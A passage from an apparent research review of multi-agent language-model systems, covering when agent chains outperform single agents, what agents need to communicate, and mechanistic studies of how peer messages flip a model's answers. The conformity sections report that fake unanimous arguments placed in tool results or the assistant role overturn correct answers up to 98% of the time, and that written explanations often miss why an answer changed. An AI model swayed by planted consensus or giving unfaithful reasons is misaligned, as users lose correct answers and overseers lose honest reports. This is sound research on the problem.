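| WebShop (online shopping) | No | +8.0 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
| TravelPlanner, strict constraints | No | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | No | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |

The chain always helped when a short message was enough, and it never helped the strongest model otherwise. This fits the theory fairly well. The trend across models is less regular, since GPT-4o-mini gained the most on TravelPlanner and lost the most on WorkBench.

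The baseline is also weaker than an ordinary single agent, because following a fixed list of subtasks often made the models perform worse. With Qwen3.5-27B on ALFWorld, an ordinary agent succeeded 90.3% of the time and the chain 89.5%, so the chain's 2.3-point gain over the baseline becomes a 0.8-point loss. With GPT-4o-mini on WebShop, the ordinary agent got 35.3% and the chain 30.3%. The experiment isolates the effect of compression, as Yu and colleagues intended, but someone deciding whether to build a chain needs the comparison with the ordinary agent.

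They also deliberately removed necessary facts from the messages. When the messages left out the object's location and state, success on ALFWorld fell by 1.5 points for the two weaker models and 5.2 for the strongest. Removing necessary facts should lower success, but these drops are surprisingly small. Perhaps the second agent could often find the object again by looking around, which the diagnosing call in the incident-report chain can't do.

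### How long a task has to be

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) presents a model that produces numerical results because its inputs are measurable failure rates. A task has $L$ steps, which fail independently and must all succeed. A step that fails with probability $\varepsilon(c)$ when the agent has $c$ tokens in its context has loss $g(c)=-\ln(1-\varepsilon(c))$. Taking logarithms lets us add the steps' losses instead of multiplying their success probabilities.

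A single agent starts with $c_0$ tokens and accumulates $k$ more at every step. In the chain, each step goes to a fresh agent that gets a summary of $s$ tokens. The "attention tax" at step $t$ is the extra loss from the longer context:

$$a_t = g(c_0+kt) - g(c_0+s+k).$$

The "handoff tax" $h$ is the extra loss from having a summary instead of the full history, apart from the effect of length. The chain wins if the attention taxes from step 2 to step $L$ add up to more than $(L-1)h$. If $g$ rises by $\lambda$ per token, this happens when

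$$L > \frac{2(h+\lambda s)}{\lambda k}.$$

Anchan and Sen's example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, with $c_0=1{,}000$, $k=400$, $s=300$, $\lambda=0.000005$ and $h=0.02$. The right-hand side is 21.5, so a single agent is better for up to 21 transactions and the chain is better from 22 on. At 22, the attention taxes add up to 0.43 and the handoff penalties to 0.42. But handing off after every transaction is wasteful. For long ledgers, the best number of steps per agent is about $\sqrt{2h/(\lambda k)}$, which here is between four and five.

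If the failure rate doesn't depend on context length, $a_t$ is zero and the single agent never loses. Tran and Kiela's theorem describes this case, since it assumes that the agent uses its context perfectly.

Anchan and Sen tested the model on generated ledgers with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight OpenAI model. Some transactions referred to earlier ones only by number, so the agent had to get the amounts from its context or from the handoff note. The single agent's failure rate per step rose from 2.7% with under 2,000 tokens of context to 71% with over 36,000. They used these failure rates and a separate measurement of the handoff tax to calculate how often a single agent and a chain with five transactions per agent should get a whole ledger right. The calculation left out percentage fees, which go wrong whenever an earlier balance is wrong.

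| Transactions | Single agent, predicted / observed | Chain, predicted / observed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% / 50% | 61% / 69% |
| 50 | 1% / 6% | 27% / 24% |
| 100 | 0% / 0% | 7% / 11% |

This is the closest any of these theories comes to predicting a chain's behaviour from measurements of its parts. Anchan and Sen settled the details of the calculation after the runs were complete, so it isn't quite a forecast. The predicted crossover is at 10 transactions, but they tested nothing shorter than 20. The handoff tax was also too small to measure precisely, with a 95% interval that includes zero. The test therefore mainly confirms that long contexts hurt this model's performance on this task.

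In an earlier trial with the same model, irrelevant text of up to 63,000 tokens had almost no effect on its arithmetic, but 25.5% of its responses didn't follow the requested answer format, compared with none when there was no extra text. The crossover therefore depends on whether format errors count as failures, as they would for a strict program reading the answers but might not for a person.

A single agent that wrote itself a note and cleared its context every five transactions would lose information at each handoff and keep its contexts short, just as a chain of agents does. Anchan and Sen therefore describe one version of the multi-agent advantage as "a statement about context management".

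### What the agents have to tell each other

The models so far treat the message as given. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, asked what the message needs to contain. In one of their examples, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the company delivered. Both types are equally likely. If each agent reports its probability that the order is correct, both say 50%, whatever they have seen. These reports are accurate but give no information about whether the order is correct. If each agent instead named the connector it knows about, the two names would settle the question.

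This matters in practice because agents in real systems often exchange opinions and confidence levels. In an extended version with capacities and temperature limits, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the specifications gave it in all 60. Probabilities were enough in another task, where three sensors made independent errors about the same machine, because each sensor reading was evidence by itself. A connector type is useful only when the other connector's type is also known.

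Sometimes the sender doesn't have the information needed to select what is relevant. Suppose one agent has a manual with 64 yes-or-no entries and another has the error code to look up. If the agent with the manual sends first, it must send all 64 bits to guarantee that the right entry is included. If the other agent sends the error code first, 6 bits for the code and 1 for the reply are enough. Chu and Shen tested both orders with a limit of 64 tokens on messages. For both Qwen models, sending the code first gave 100 correct answers out of 100, and sending manual entries without having the code gave 74. But when the whole manual was packed into a compact encoding that fitted the limit, sending the code first had no advantage. The third model, Gemma-4-E4B, omitted the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges and did slightly worse when the code was supposed to be sent first.

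Even a complete message may not be enough if the receiving model can't do enough computation to use it. Qwen3.5-27B received a complete manual of 1,024 entries in the compact code but got only 22 of 25 lookups right when it could reason for up to 4,096 tokens. With the same manual and a limit of 32,768 tokens, it got all 25 right.

In *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) proved how the necessary communication grows for three kinds of task. They divide an input of length $N$ equally among $w$ agents, each a simplified transformer whose attention heads attend to only one position at a time. The table shows each growth rate, ignoring constant factors.

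| Task | Total computation | Time, if agents work in parallel | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up one fact | $w$ | Constant | Constant |
| Tracking a changing state | $N$ | $N/w+\log w$ | $w$ |
| Following $k$ linked facts | $wk$ | $k$ | $k$ |

For a lookup, every agent has the question, and only the agent with the answer needs to send a message. Checking whether a string of 1,024 bits has an odd number of ones is a state-tracking task. If 32 agents each process 32 bits and then combine their results in pairs over five rounds, the check takes about 37 steps instead of 1,024, but it requires about 31 messages. Using more agents doesn't speed up a question such as "Who is the boss of the friend of George?", because an agent can't look up the boss until the friend has been found. If different agents hold the facts, they have to exchange messages at every link.

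Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also proved that a single agent can imitate any such team with the same total computation, up to a constant factor. A team can therefore save time or fit a longer input, but it can't reduce the total computation by more than a constant factor. These proofs show what some transformer could do, which an actual model may not have learned. In tests with Llama-3.3-70B, the recommended methods generally beat a vote among agents that each had the full input, and the advantage grew with length, though the vote sometimes won when there were only four linked facts.

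### Why the studies disagree

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that communication between agents works better than voting, but Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found no such advantage for debate. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, five debating agents scored 56.7% using about 19,600 tokens, while a vote over 16 independent answers scored 58.1% using about 14,000. The findings probably differ because the tasks did. Rizvi-Martel's agents divided a long input among themselves, whereas the five debating agents all read the same short question and repeated one another's work.

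The meaning of "equal budget" matters too. Tran and Kiela counted only thinking tokens, whereas Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counted everything the models read and wrote. In the ledger experiment, no single token budget would have been fair for both 20 and 100 transactions. With 20, the chain wrote twice as many tokens as the single agent, mostly in handoff notes. With 100, both wrote about the same number, but the single agent read 2 million tokens per ledger and the chain read 0.2 million.

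Some of the most optimistic results don't equalise budgets. Anchan and Sen discuss a 2025 theorem by Tang and colleagues, in which a team's advantage over a single agent grows without limit as tasks get longer. The team gets several independent attempts at every step and the single agent gets one, so the theorem describes the benefit of extra attempts that aren't counted against a budget. Meyerson and colleagues (2025) tested division of labour with a system that solved a million-step puzzle without an error, giving each step to fresh agents and taking a vote. The handoffs lost almost nothing because the message between steps contained the complete state of the puzzle, which is possible in few real tasks.

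The findings on whether stronger models gain more from a chain are harder to reconcile. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the strongest model usually gained least. But Anchan and Sen also cite a test by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which the agent had to extract investors' transactions from long price tables. There, the strongest model gained by far the most when the task was divided according to a design by experts. GPT-5's score rose from 57.0 to 96.5 points, GPT-OSS-120B's from 26.1 to 36.1, and GPT-4o's from 22.1 to 22.6.

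A chain may help mainly when a model can do the parts of a task but not the whole, which would explain both patterns. GPT-4o apparently failed even on the parts, while Qwen3.5-27B could already do most of ALFWorld in one context. If so, better models will make chains unnecessary for some tasks and practical for some longer ones. Any measured crossover, such as the one at 10 transactions, would then apply only to the model and task it was measured on.

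## How does one agent's message change what another agent computes?

A model receives another agent's message as more text in its prompt. Researchers have traced how such text changes an answer in several small open models. Attention heads in the middle layers carry information from the message to the position where the answer begins. The effect depends heavily on how many agents agree and on whether the prompt presents the message as a user's words or as the model's own. Nearly all of these experiments study one receiving model at a time, so they explain at most one step in a chain of agents.

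### Three models against one right answer

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, ran the most complete experiment of this kind. They started with 400 humanities questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly with a probability above 80%. They added messages from three other small models, which they had instructed to argue for the same wrong answer. They followed these messages with the line "All three models agree the answer is" and the wrong letter. The prompt ended with "The correct answer is (", which forced Llama to give a letter next.

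One question is what Kant considered good without qualification. The options are (A) right action, (B) good consequences, (C) happiness and (D) a good will. Llama chooses D when given only the question, but A after the three models have argued for A.

Kumarappan and Mujoo used activation patching to find out where the change happens. They copied the hidden state at the answer position from the run without messages into the run with them, one layer at a time. On the Kant question, copying it at layer 16 brought the probability of D back up. The layers above 16 can still attend to the messages, so most of the messages' influence must have reached the answer position by layer 16.

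Across all 400 questions, the messages lowered the average probability of the right answer by 76 percentage points. Copying the clean state at layers 10 to 12 restored none of the loss, presumably because later layers picked up the messages again. Copying it at layer 14 restored 29 points, at layer 16 it restored 67 points, and from layer 18 onward it restored about 96% of the loss. Patching the components separately showed that the recovery came from attention, while the MLPs had no measurable effect. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern in the same layers.

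*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of attention by stopping every attention layer from reading the messages that disagreed with the receiver. This removed all of the messages' effect in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, but only 80% of it in Qwen3.5-9B. In Qwen3.5-9B, 24 of the 32 layers pass information forward through a running memory, which this method can't block.

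The logit lens applies the model's final unembedding step to an earlier hidden state to show which answer that state already favours. It gives almost the same location as the patching. On the Kant question, A first overtakes D at layer 17.

Kumarappan and Mujoo also trained a linear probe on runs without messages to predict the right letter from the hidden state. On the Kant question with messages, the final-layer probe predicts A with 81% confidence. Over all questions, the probe's accuracy fell to 18.75% with messages. Guessing would give about 25%, so the messages had shifted the hidden states towards wrong answers, not just obscured the right one.

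Overall, Llama switched to the wrong answer on 75.75% of the questions when three models argued for it, compared with 44% when a single user insisted on it. Padding the user's message to the length of the three models' messages raised the rate only to 45.5%, so length doesn't explain the difference. The 75.75% probably understates the models' influence, because 15–22% of their messages accidentally argued for the right answer. On questions without such messages, the rate was 85%.

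Kumarappan and Mujoo based these percentages on Llama's hidden states, not its printed answers. They counted a question as flipped if the hidden state at layer 25 was closer to the typical state for the wrong letter than to the one for the right letter. The large fall in the right answer's probability confirms that the output changed too, but only for a model that has to reply with a letter at once. Without the forced ending, the measure was unreliable. In a version with four unanimous models, it gave a flip rate of 68% when the researchers used 400 questions to define the typical states and 49% when they used 2,000. With 2,000, it also counted 38.5% of questions as flipped when all four models had argued for the right answer.

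### Does pressure suppress features or switch on new ones?

Llama might choose A because the messages activate features for going along with others, or because they weaken the features that led to D. To find out, Kumarappan and Mujoo used an SAE at layer 19. They took the 100 features that the messages had changed most and clamped each one at its average value from runs without messages. On 50 of the questions, this lowered the probability of the wrong answer by 21.9 points.

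Clamping only the features the messages had weakened lowered it by 15.6 points, compared with 2.3 points for clamping only those they had strengthened. Most of the weakened features were normally active on humanities content. Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that pressure mainly suppresses features the model already uses for such questions and doesn't switch on a special circuit for agreeing.

The evidence supports suppression but doesn't rule out such a circuit. By layer 18, the messages had already had nearly all their effect on the answer position. A feature for "everyone agrees" could have caused the change at layer 15 and no longer mattered at layer 19, where the clamping was done. The clamping also raised the probability of the right answer by only 3.5 points, because most of the freed probability went to the other two wrong options. This is expected, because a feature's average over many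 questions doesn't contain the information that the answer to this one is D.

In another intervention to support their conclusion, Kumarappan and Mujoo calculated the average difference between hidden states with and without messages at layer 25, then subtracted four times that difference. The probability of the wrong answer fell by 32.5 points. However, the subtraction reverses both what the messages added and what they removed, so it can't distinguish suppression from activation.

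A large change to a model's activations can also change the output without restoring the original computation. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) found that steering at the size of a typical natural change did almost nothing, while the steering vectors that worked were 77 times that size in a Qwen model and 26 times in a Llama model.

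### Is preference training the cause?

A common explanation for this kind of agreement is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. People may prefer to hear that they are right, so the training could teach a model to agree with whoever is speaking. If this were the main cause, base models, which have only learned to predict text, should change their answers less often.

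Instruction-tuned models generally don't change their answers under pressure more often than base models do. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared base and instruction-tuned versions of four model families under three kinds of pressure, using only questions that both versions could answer correctly. The base version changed its answer at least as often as the tuned version in 10 of the 12 comparisons. When the messages applying pressure appeared as the model's own earlier output, the base version of Qwen-2.5-7B changed its answer on 92% of questions and the tuned version on 38%.

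This is good evidence that the vulnerability exists before preference training and that later training often reduces it. Both exceptions were in Mistral-7B, where tuning may have made the vulnerability worse. The evidence doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because instruction tuning also includes training on example answers.

The tuned models also differed widely in how easily they were swayed. Three named models changed Mistral's answer on 87% of the questions it knew and Llama's on 76%, but Gemma-2-9B's on only 15% and Qwen-2.5-7B's on 8%. The detailed account of layers and features therefore comes from one of the more easily swayed models.

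### Who seems to be speaking, and how many agree

Kumarappan and Mujoo presented the same wrong arguments to Llama in different ways. They also asked the other models to make arguments that were as weak as possible, and repeated each test with those.

| How the arguments appear in the prompt | Flips, persuasive arguments | Flips, weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Three unlabelled arguments in a user's message | 35.75% | 10.25% |
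| The same, with a closing line that all three agree | 81% | 45.5% |
| Three named models in a user's message, with the closing line | 75.75% | 30.25% |
| Three named models in the assistant role, with the closing line | 97.75% | 93% |
| Three named models in a tool result, with the closing line | 98% | 99.75% |

The closing line adds 45 points to the effect of the persuasive unlabelled arguments, although it contains no new argument. Naming the models adds nothing further. The claim is also more effective when it fits the rest of the prompt. After three arguments, saying that "3 out of 3 sources" agreed flipped 82% of answers, whereas saying that "100 out of 100 sources" agreed flipped 65%. Stating that the wrong letter was correct, without any arguments, flipped 64%.

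Llama almost always followed other models' text when it was placed in the assistant role, which normally holds Llama's own replies, even though the text still carried the other models' names and even when its arguments were nearly nonsensical. Batra and colleagues found a similar effect in all three models they tested. They swapped the labels on the receiver's previous answer and a peer's answer without changing the wording. The receiver gave more weight to whichever answer was labeled as its own, and the label mattered about 40 times as much as the answer's position in the prompt. A harness that stores other agents' messages in the assistant role could therefore make those messages more persuasive.

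The role also affects how many agents have to agree before Llama flips. When a user's message gave four models' answers, three wrong and one right, Llama flipped on 12.75% of questions. When all four were wrong, it flipped on 80.25%. In the assistant role, three wrong answers out of four flipped it on 60.25%. Patching showed that the influence arrived in the same range of layers in both roles, so the role seems to change how much agreement it takes but not where the change happens.

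This explains why a single dissenter can be so effective. When one of three models argued for the right answer, the flip rate fell from 75.75% to 5.25% in a user's message, from 97.75% to 24.5% in the assistant role, and from 97.75% to 44.25% in a tool result. A dissenter that named the right answer without arguing for it achieved 80–90% of the reduction.

Kumarappan and Mujoo patched hidden states from runs with a dissenter into runs without one, using 50 questions. At layers 14 to 18, this restored 73% as much of the right answer's probability as patching in states from runs with no messages. The dissenter apparently keeps those layers close to the state they are in when there are no messages.

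Results from a wider set of models are much less encouraging. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models the same wrong answer from seven peers and varied which group the peers were in. The groups were AI systems and humans, different model families, or just the labels "Blue" and "Green". The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when there were no groups, 16.7% when the peers were in their own group, and 7.6% when the peers were in the other group.

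One peer with the right answer made no significant difference to conformity if it belonged to the same group as the majority. When the majority came from the model's own group and the correct peer from the other group, conformity rose to 21.4%. The models in this study conformed far less than Llama did in the other experiment, so a dissenter had less conformity to reduce, but that can't explain why a correct answer would increase it. Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of the group effects. Soffer and colleagues measured only answers, so we don't know whether group labels act through the same middle layers.

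### Changing an answer without losing the old one

A model that switches to its peers' answer may still compute part of what led to its own. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, tested this with questions that have an unstated middle step. For example, "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located" requires Spain. Scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. The researchers then used the Jacobian lens to check whether the middle step was among the 100 tokens that the hidden state most strongly suggested. (Hardly any agents gave in on capitals, so the results come mostly from questions about birthplaces and universities.)

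| Model | Agents that gave in | Lead of the original middle step over an unrelated one | The same, with the agent's earlier answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 85 points | 43 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 22 points | 29 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 24 points | 37 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 3 points | 25 points |

The last two columns cover only agents that gave in and show how much more often the original middle step was among the top 100 than an unrelated step was. Agents in all four models still represented the original step when their earlier answer was hidden, so they must have worked it out again from the question while stating the peers' answer. Llama's 3 points fit the idea that pressure suppresses its normal features, but the 25 points suggest the suppression is incomplete.

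An agent can represent Spain without believing that the answer is Madrid. Ni and Zou added the direction for the original middle step to the hidden states of agents that had given in. This restored the original answer in up to 41% of cases in Qwen3.5-4B and 19% in Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated direction. It had no effect in Gemma or Llama. A low reading for the middle step is also hard to interpret, because the step largely disappeared even when nobody tried to persuade the agents and a coordinator just ordered them to report a certain answer.

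Hiding an agent's earlier answer also changed how often it gave in, but the direction of the change depended on the model. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 89% of questions instead of 8%, while Llama gave in on 71% instead of 90%. Engineers can therefore change how easily agents agree by choosing whether to show them their own previous answers.

The explanation an agent writes may not reveal how it came to change its answer. Batra and colleagues forced agents to answer right after reading their peers' messages, before writing any reasoning. In cases where the agent went on to change its answer, the forced answer already matched the new one 49–65% of the time, depending on the model. When agents reconsidered without seeing any messages, the figure was 13–35%.

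The content of a message still matters. In Qwen3.5-9B, the peers' reasoning without their final answers shifted the receiver's preference about twice as much as the answers alone. This comparison may overstate the importance of the arguments, because reasoning usually reveals which answer it supports.

### Different reasons to agree

Social psychologists distinguish informational conformity, where people follow others who may know more, from normative conformity, where people follow others to gain acceptance or avoid conflict. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, looked for the same distinction in six models. They asked each model to vote on whether a group should display a banana or an apple, a question with no right answer. The prompt assigned the model a preference for one fruit, and its peers favoured the other.

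Four of the six models followed their peers more often when the vote was public than when it was secret. GPT-5.1 did so only when it was told that the vote would affect a performance review or that the group would keep working together. In the test of informational conformity, telling the models that their peers had seen the room increased agreement in five of them.

Bito and colleagues then measured how the hidden state of Llama-3.1-70B changed when the ballot became public and when the peers had seen the room. The two changes pointed in largely different directions up to about layer 25, but became much more similar in the last five layers. The researchers suggest that the two kinds of conformity have different internal mechanisms. But a sentence about a ballot and a sentence about a room would probably change the early layers differently even if neither affected the vote. Patching could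 test whether either change causes the agreement.

Frontier models still conform too, though the evidence is only behavioural. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, had six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, fill a gap in each of ten sentences 100 times. Each model then chose between two words after reading that the other participants had all picked the one it favoured less. With ten participants, choices shifted by 49 points on average towards a word the model had sometimes written itself, by 30 points towards a close synonym it had never written, and not at all towards a word with a very different meaning. This looks more like resolving uncertainty than giving in to the group. The test covered only word choice, so it doesn't show whether these models would stick to D on the Kant question.

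### Can a model reject only the harmful advice?

Agents are supposed to correct one another, so a model in a team shouldn't ignore every disagreement. Ideally, it would accept changes that fix mistakes and reject changes that introduce them. Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, points out that a change is harmful exactly when the original answer was right. A filter that blocks only harmful changes therefore has to determine whether the original answer was right.

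Hu measured how well a model's stated confidence, output probabilities and hidden states distinguish harmful changes of answer from useful ones, across six model families. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89. A filter based on confidence could catch about 95% of harmful changes, but only by blocking most of the useful ones. A classifier given the model's written reasons for changing its answer did no better than chance.

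Hu also steered models along the direction in their hidden states that best distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Steering made harmful and useful changes of answer more or less frequent together, so the direction seems to affect how readily a model changes its answer, whether or not it should. If the direction controlled a model's judgment of its own answer, steering might have stopped harmful changes and allowed useful ones.

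The argument is simple and convincing for filters that rely only on what the model already knows. Hu's definition also counts a change from one wrong answer to another as useful, but blocking that change would do no harm. The peers in these experiments supplied votes and sometimes confidence levels, but no evidence. An agent that can check new information isn't subject to the same limit. For example, if another agent blames the operator, the diagnosing call at the plant could open the maintenance log. Hu likewise recommends adding information before the model revises its answer, and avoiding panels that are unanimous only because their members make the same mistakes. Unanimous wrong panels caused about 2.2 times as many harmful changes as mixed ones.

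### From one receiver to a whole chain

*Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models* (Lee, Lauscher and Albrecht, 2025) called for researchers to trace how representations spread between agents, because most work on groups of agents described only their behaviour. Experiments since then have mainly studied the agent that receives a message. Kumarappan and Mujoo, for example, told the other models what to argue and saved their messages in advance, so those models' internal computation could not affect the result.

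*Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) connects a message to the receiver's computation more systematically. It measures the message's effect while keeping the task and earlier conversation fixed, then replaces selected activations in the receiver to see whether they reproduce that effect. *ValueFlow* (2026) studies a larger system, with successive layers of five agents. It changes the values of the agents in the first layer and tracks value scores through the later ones. How easily a single agent changed strongly predicted how far the change spread, but the agents' scores don't identify which features carried it.

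To follow a feature through the incident-report chain, we would need to intervene in both calls. Suppose the summarising call has a feature for the backwards valve. We would suppress it, sample many summaries and count how many still mention the valve. Next, we would give the diagnosing call summaries with and without the valve and compare its answers. As before, let 70% of summaries mention the valve, and let a mention raise the chance of a correct diagnosis from 5% to 95%. If suppressing the feature reduces the 70% to 20%, its effect on the chain's success rate is

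$$(0.70-0.20)\times(0.95-0.05)=0.45.$$

We would also need to find the feature in the diagnosing call that responds to the valve and hold it at the level it has when the summary doesn't mention a valve. If a mention then raised the chance of a correct diagnosis by only 30 percentage points instead of 90, that feature would account for the other 60. The path through both features would account for $0.50\times0.60=0.30$ of the total effect of 0.45.

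The multiplication works only if the summaries differ in no relevant way except whether they mention the valve. We would have to sort the summaries into finer groups if suppressing the feature also made them emphasize the alarm more. If the two calls use different models, their features come from different dictionaries, so we can match features only by what they respond to and what they do. When agents reply to each other, the altered message can also affect its sender in the next round, which adds another route to measure.

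The computation needed would also grow quickly. The patching experiment on Llama took about four hours on one consumer graphics card, for 400 questions with one-letter answers. A summary is far longer, and the experimenter would have to sample many summaries for every feature tested. Outside researchers can't do any of this with the leading commercial models because they have no access to the hidden states.

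## Can the ideas that agents share be recovered from their internal states?

Shared ideas can be recovered in simulations, at least in part. A theory from 2025 gives conditions under which the hidden states of several agents together determine which underlying factors the agents share and which affect only one of them. Nobody has shown that real language models meet these conditions. The main system built on the theory does well on maths problems, but that is weak evidence that it has recovered anything the agents share.

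### When data determine hidden causes

Suppose two agents recommend ways of getting to the airport, and we want to recover the considerations behind their recommendations, such as luggage or speed, from their hidden states alone. At best we can recover these considerations up to relabelling, because the data don't determine their order. Hidden causes like these are identifiable if every model that fits the data perfectly contains the same causes, apart from their order and the scale on which each is measured.

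Without further assumptions this is hopeless. Let $H$ be the hidden states, $Z$ the causes and $f$ the process that turns causes into states, so $H=f(Z)$. For any invertible function $h$, the causes $h(Z)$ and the process $f\circ h^{-1}$ produce exactly the same states. We could replace luggage and speed with their sum and their difference, and no amount of data would reveal the swap. (The XOR network had a similar problem, since several circuits matched its behaviour perfectly.)

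Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration*, get further by looking at which causes affect which agents. In their model, $Z$ is a list of numbers that they call latent thoughts, $H$ joins the hidden states of all the agents before a round of discussion, and $f$ is an unknown function that is smooth and invertible. The Jacobian of $f$ is the table of derivatives $\partial H_i/\partial Z_j$, and the theory uses only the pattern of its nonzero entries:

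$$B_{ij}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \partial H_i/\partial Z_j\neq 0 \text{ for some value of } Z,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A thought belongs to an agent if it affects at least one number in that agent's hidden state.

The airport example comes from the paper. Agent 1 recommends a car because of luggage and speed, and agent 2 recommends a train because of speed and punctuality. With one row per agent instead of one per number in the hidden states, the pattern is:

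| | Luggage ($z_1$) | Speed ($z_2$) | Punctuality ($z_3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 (car) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 2 (train) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Under the theory, we choose the model with the fewest 1s among those that fit the data. Suppose a model recovers luggage and punctuality correctly but mixes luggage into speed, so that $\hat z_2=z_1+z_2$. The true speed is then $\hat z_2-\hat z_1$. Agent 2's state depends on speed, so in this model it also depends on $\hat z_1$, and its row becomes 1, 1, 1. This model has five 1s and the true one has four, so we reject the mixed model.

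### What the theorems separate

Let $Z^{(1)}$ and $Z^{(2)}$ be the sets of thoughts that belong to agents 1 and 2, with the recovered thoughts $\hat z$ numbered to match the true ones. Zheng and colleagues state three theorems.

| Subject | Statement | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared thoughts | $\partial z_i/\partial \hat z_j=0$ if $z_i$ is in both sets and $z_j$ in only one | Speed is not mixed with luggage or punctuality |
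| Private thoughts | $\partial z_i/\partial \hat z_j=0$ if $z_i$ is only in $Z^{(1)}$ and $z_j$ is in $Z^{(2)}$ | Luggage is not mixed with speed or punctuality |
| Who holds which | $B(J_{\hat f})=B(J_f)P$, where $P$ only reorders the columns | We recover the table above, without its column names |

The claim about private thoughts is too strong. A model could recover speed and punctuality correctly but replace luggage with $\hat z_1=z_1+z_2$. Agent 1's state would still depend on $\hat z_1$ and $\hat z_2$, and agent 2's on $\hat z_2$ and $\hat z_3$. The table would still have four 1s and the fit would still be perfect, but luggage would now be $\hat z_1-\hat z_2$, a mixture that the theorem rules out. One could exclude this mixture by also assuming that luggage and speed are statistically independent, but the theorem doesn't assume this. The rest of the claim holds in the example, because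 mixing punctuality into luggage would add a fifth 1 to the table.

Even where the theorems hold, they let us separate groups of thoughts but not always the individual thoughts within a group. If agent 1 also cared about cost and agent 2 didn't, luggage and cost would have identical columns. Their sum and difference would fit as well as the originals, so we could recover the pair but not its members. A third agent that considered cost but not luggage would help. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a general theory, in which we can recover every variable if comparisons between the observed quantities isolate each one. In the paper's simulations, recovery succeeded when the data met this condition and failed when every variable affected everything.

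Comparing whole agents separates thoughts only by which agents have them. With three agents, this gives at most seven groups: one for each agent alone, one for each pair, and one for all three. Comparing individual numbers within the hidden states could split these groups further, but only if those numbers depend on different thoughts.

The theorems also don't establish what a variable means. They would show that some variable affects both agents, but a person would still have to work out that it stands for speed. It might not stand for anything people have a word for.

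### Do language models meet the assumptions?

If $f$ is invertible, the joined hidden states determine every thought exactly. This allows no noise, so anything that changes the states has to count as a thought, including a random draw between "car" and "taxi" earlier in the answer. There also can't be more thoughts than numbers in the joined states. If the superposition hypothesis is right, a model has too many features for all of them to be thoughts in this sense.

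The data must also vary enough that the derivatives of each number in the hidden states, taken with respect to the thoughts, point in as many independent directions across the dataset as there are thoughts affecting that number. Suppose one number in agent 1's state is $z_1+2z_2$. Its derivatives are $(1,2)$ everywhere, which is only one direction, so the condition fails. If the number is instead $z_1+z_2^2$, its derivatives are $(1,2z_2)$. These are $(1,0)$ when $z_2=0$ and $(1,2)$ when $z_2=1$, which are independent directions, so the condition holds.

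The theorems therefore don't cover linear mixtures, unless each number depends on a single thought. Ordinary SAEs assume that hidden states are linear mixtures, so the more closely real hidden states fit that assumption, the less the theorems apply to them.

Another condition excludes fitted models in which real dependencies happen to cancel out. It compares the fitted model with the true one, so we can't check it from the data.

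### From the theory to ThoughtComm

Zheng and colleagues used the theory to build a system called ThoughtComm. Its agents still exchange text, but each also receives an input computed from the hidden states of all the agents.

Before each round, the system joins the hidden states of the last token that each agent wrote. An autoencoder converts the result $H$ into a list of recovered thoughts $\hat Z$ and back again. Its training minimises

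$$\|H-\hat f(\hat Z)\|_2^2+\|J_{\hat f}\|_1.$$

An ordinary SAE penalises active features. This autoencoder instead penalises derivatives, which is meant to make each thought affect as few numbers as possible.

The system then routes to each agent only the thoughts that affect that agent's hidden state, each with a weight that depends on how many agents share it. A small network called the adapter turns these thoughts into a prefix, which is one or more vectors that the system places before the agent's prompt as if they were token embeddings.

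In the airport example, routing would give agent 1 luggage and speed, which it had already considered, but not punctuality, the one idea agent 2 could add. Agent 1 could learn from the weights that speed is shared, but it would have to learn about punctuality from agent 2's text.

The training also departs from the theorems, which require a perfect fit and as few nonzero derivatives as possible. The formula penalises the size of the derivatives, which can shrink without any of them reaching zero. For example, multiplying every recovered thought by ten divides all the derivatives by ten but leaves the same ones nonzero. The autoencoder and the adapter are trained on 500 questions, whereas the joined state of three copies of Llama-3-8B has 12,288 numbers. A perfect fit to the distribution of those states can't be achieved, so the guarantees don't apply to the trained system.

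### Results in simulations and on maths problems

The simulations support the theory. With two observed groups and three hidden parts, as in the airport example, the autoencoder recovered the shared part and both private parts, while a version without the penalty mixed them up. In larger simulations with 124 to 1,024 variables, it recovered most of them. Zheng and colleagues could check these results because they generated the data with random invertible functions and knew the true variables. The same check isn't possible for a language model, because nobody knows its true variables.

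In the practical test, three agents debated each question for two rounds. The comparison system, Multiagent Finetuning, trains the language models themselves for different roles in the debate. The table shows accuracy on 500 questions from each of two maths benchmarks.

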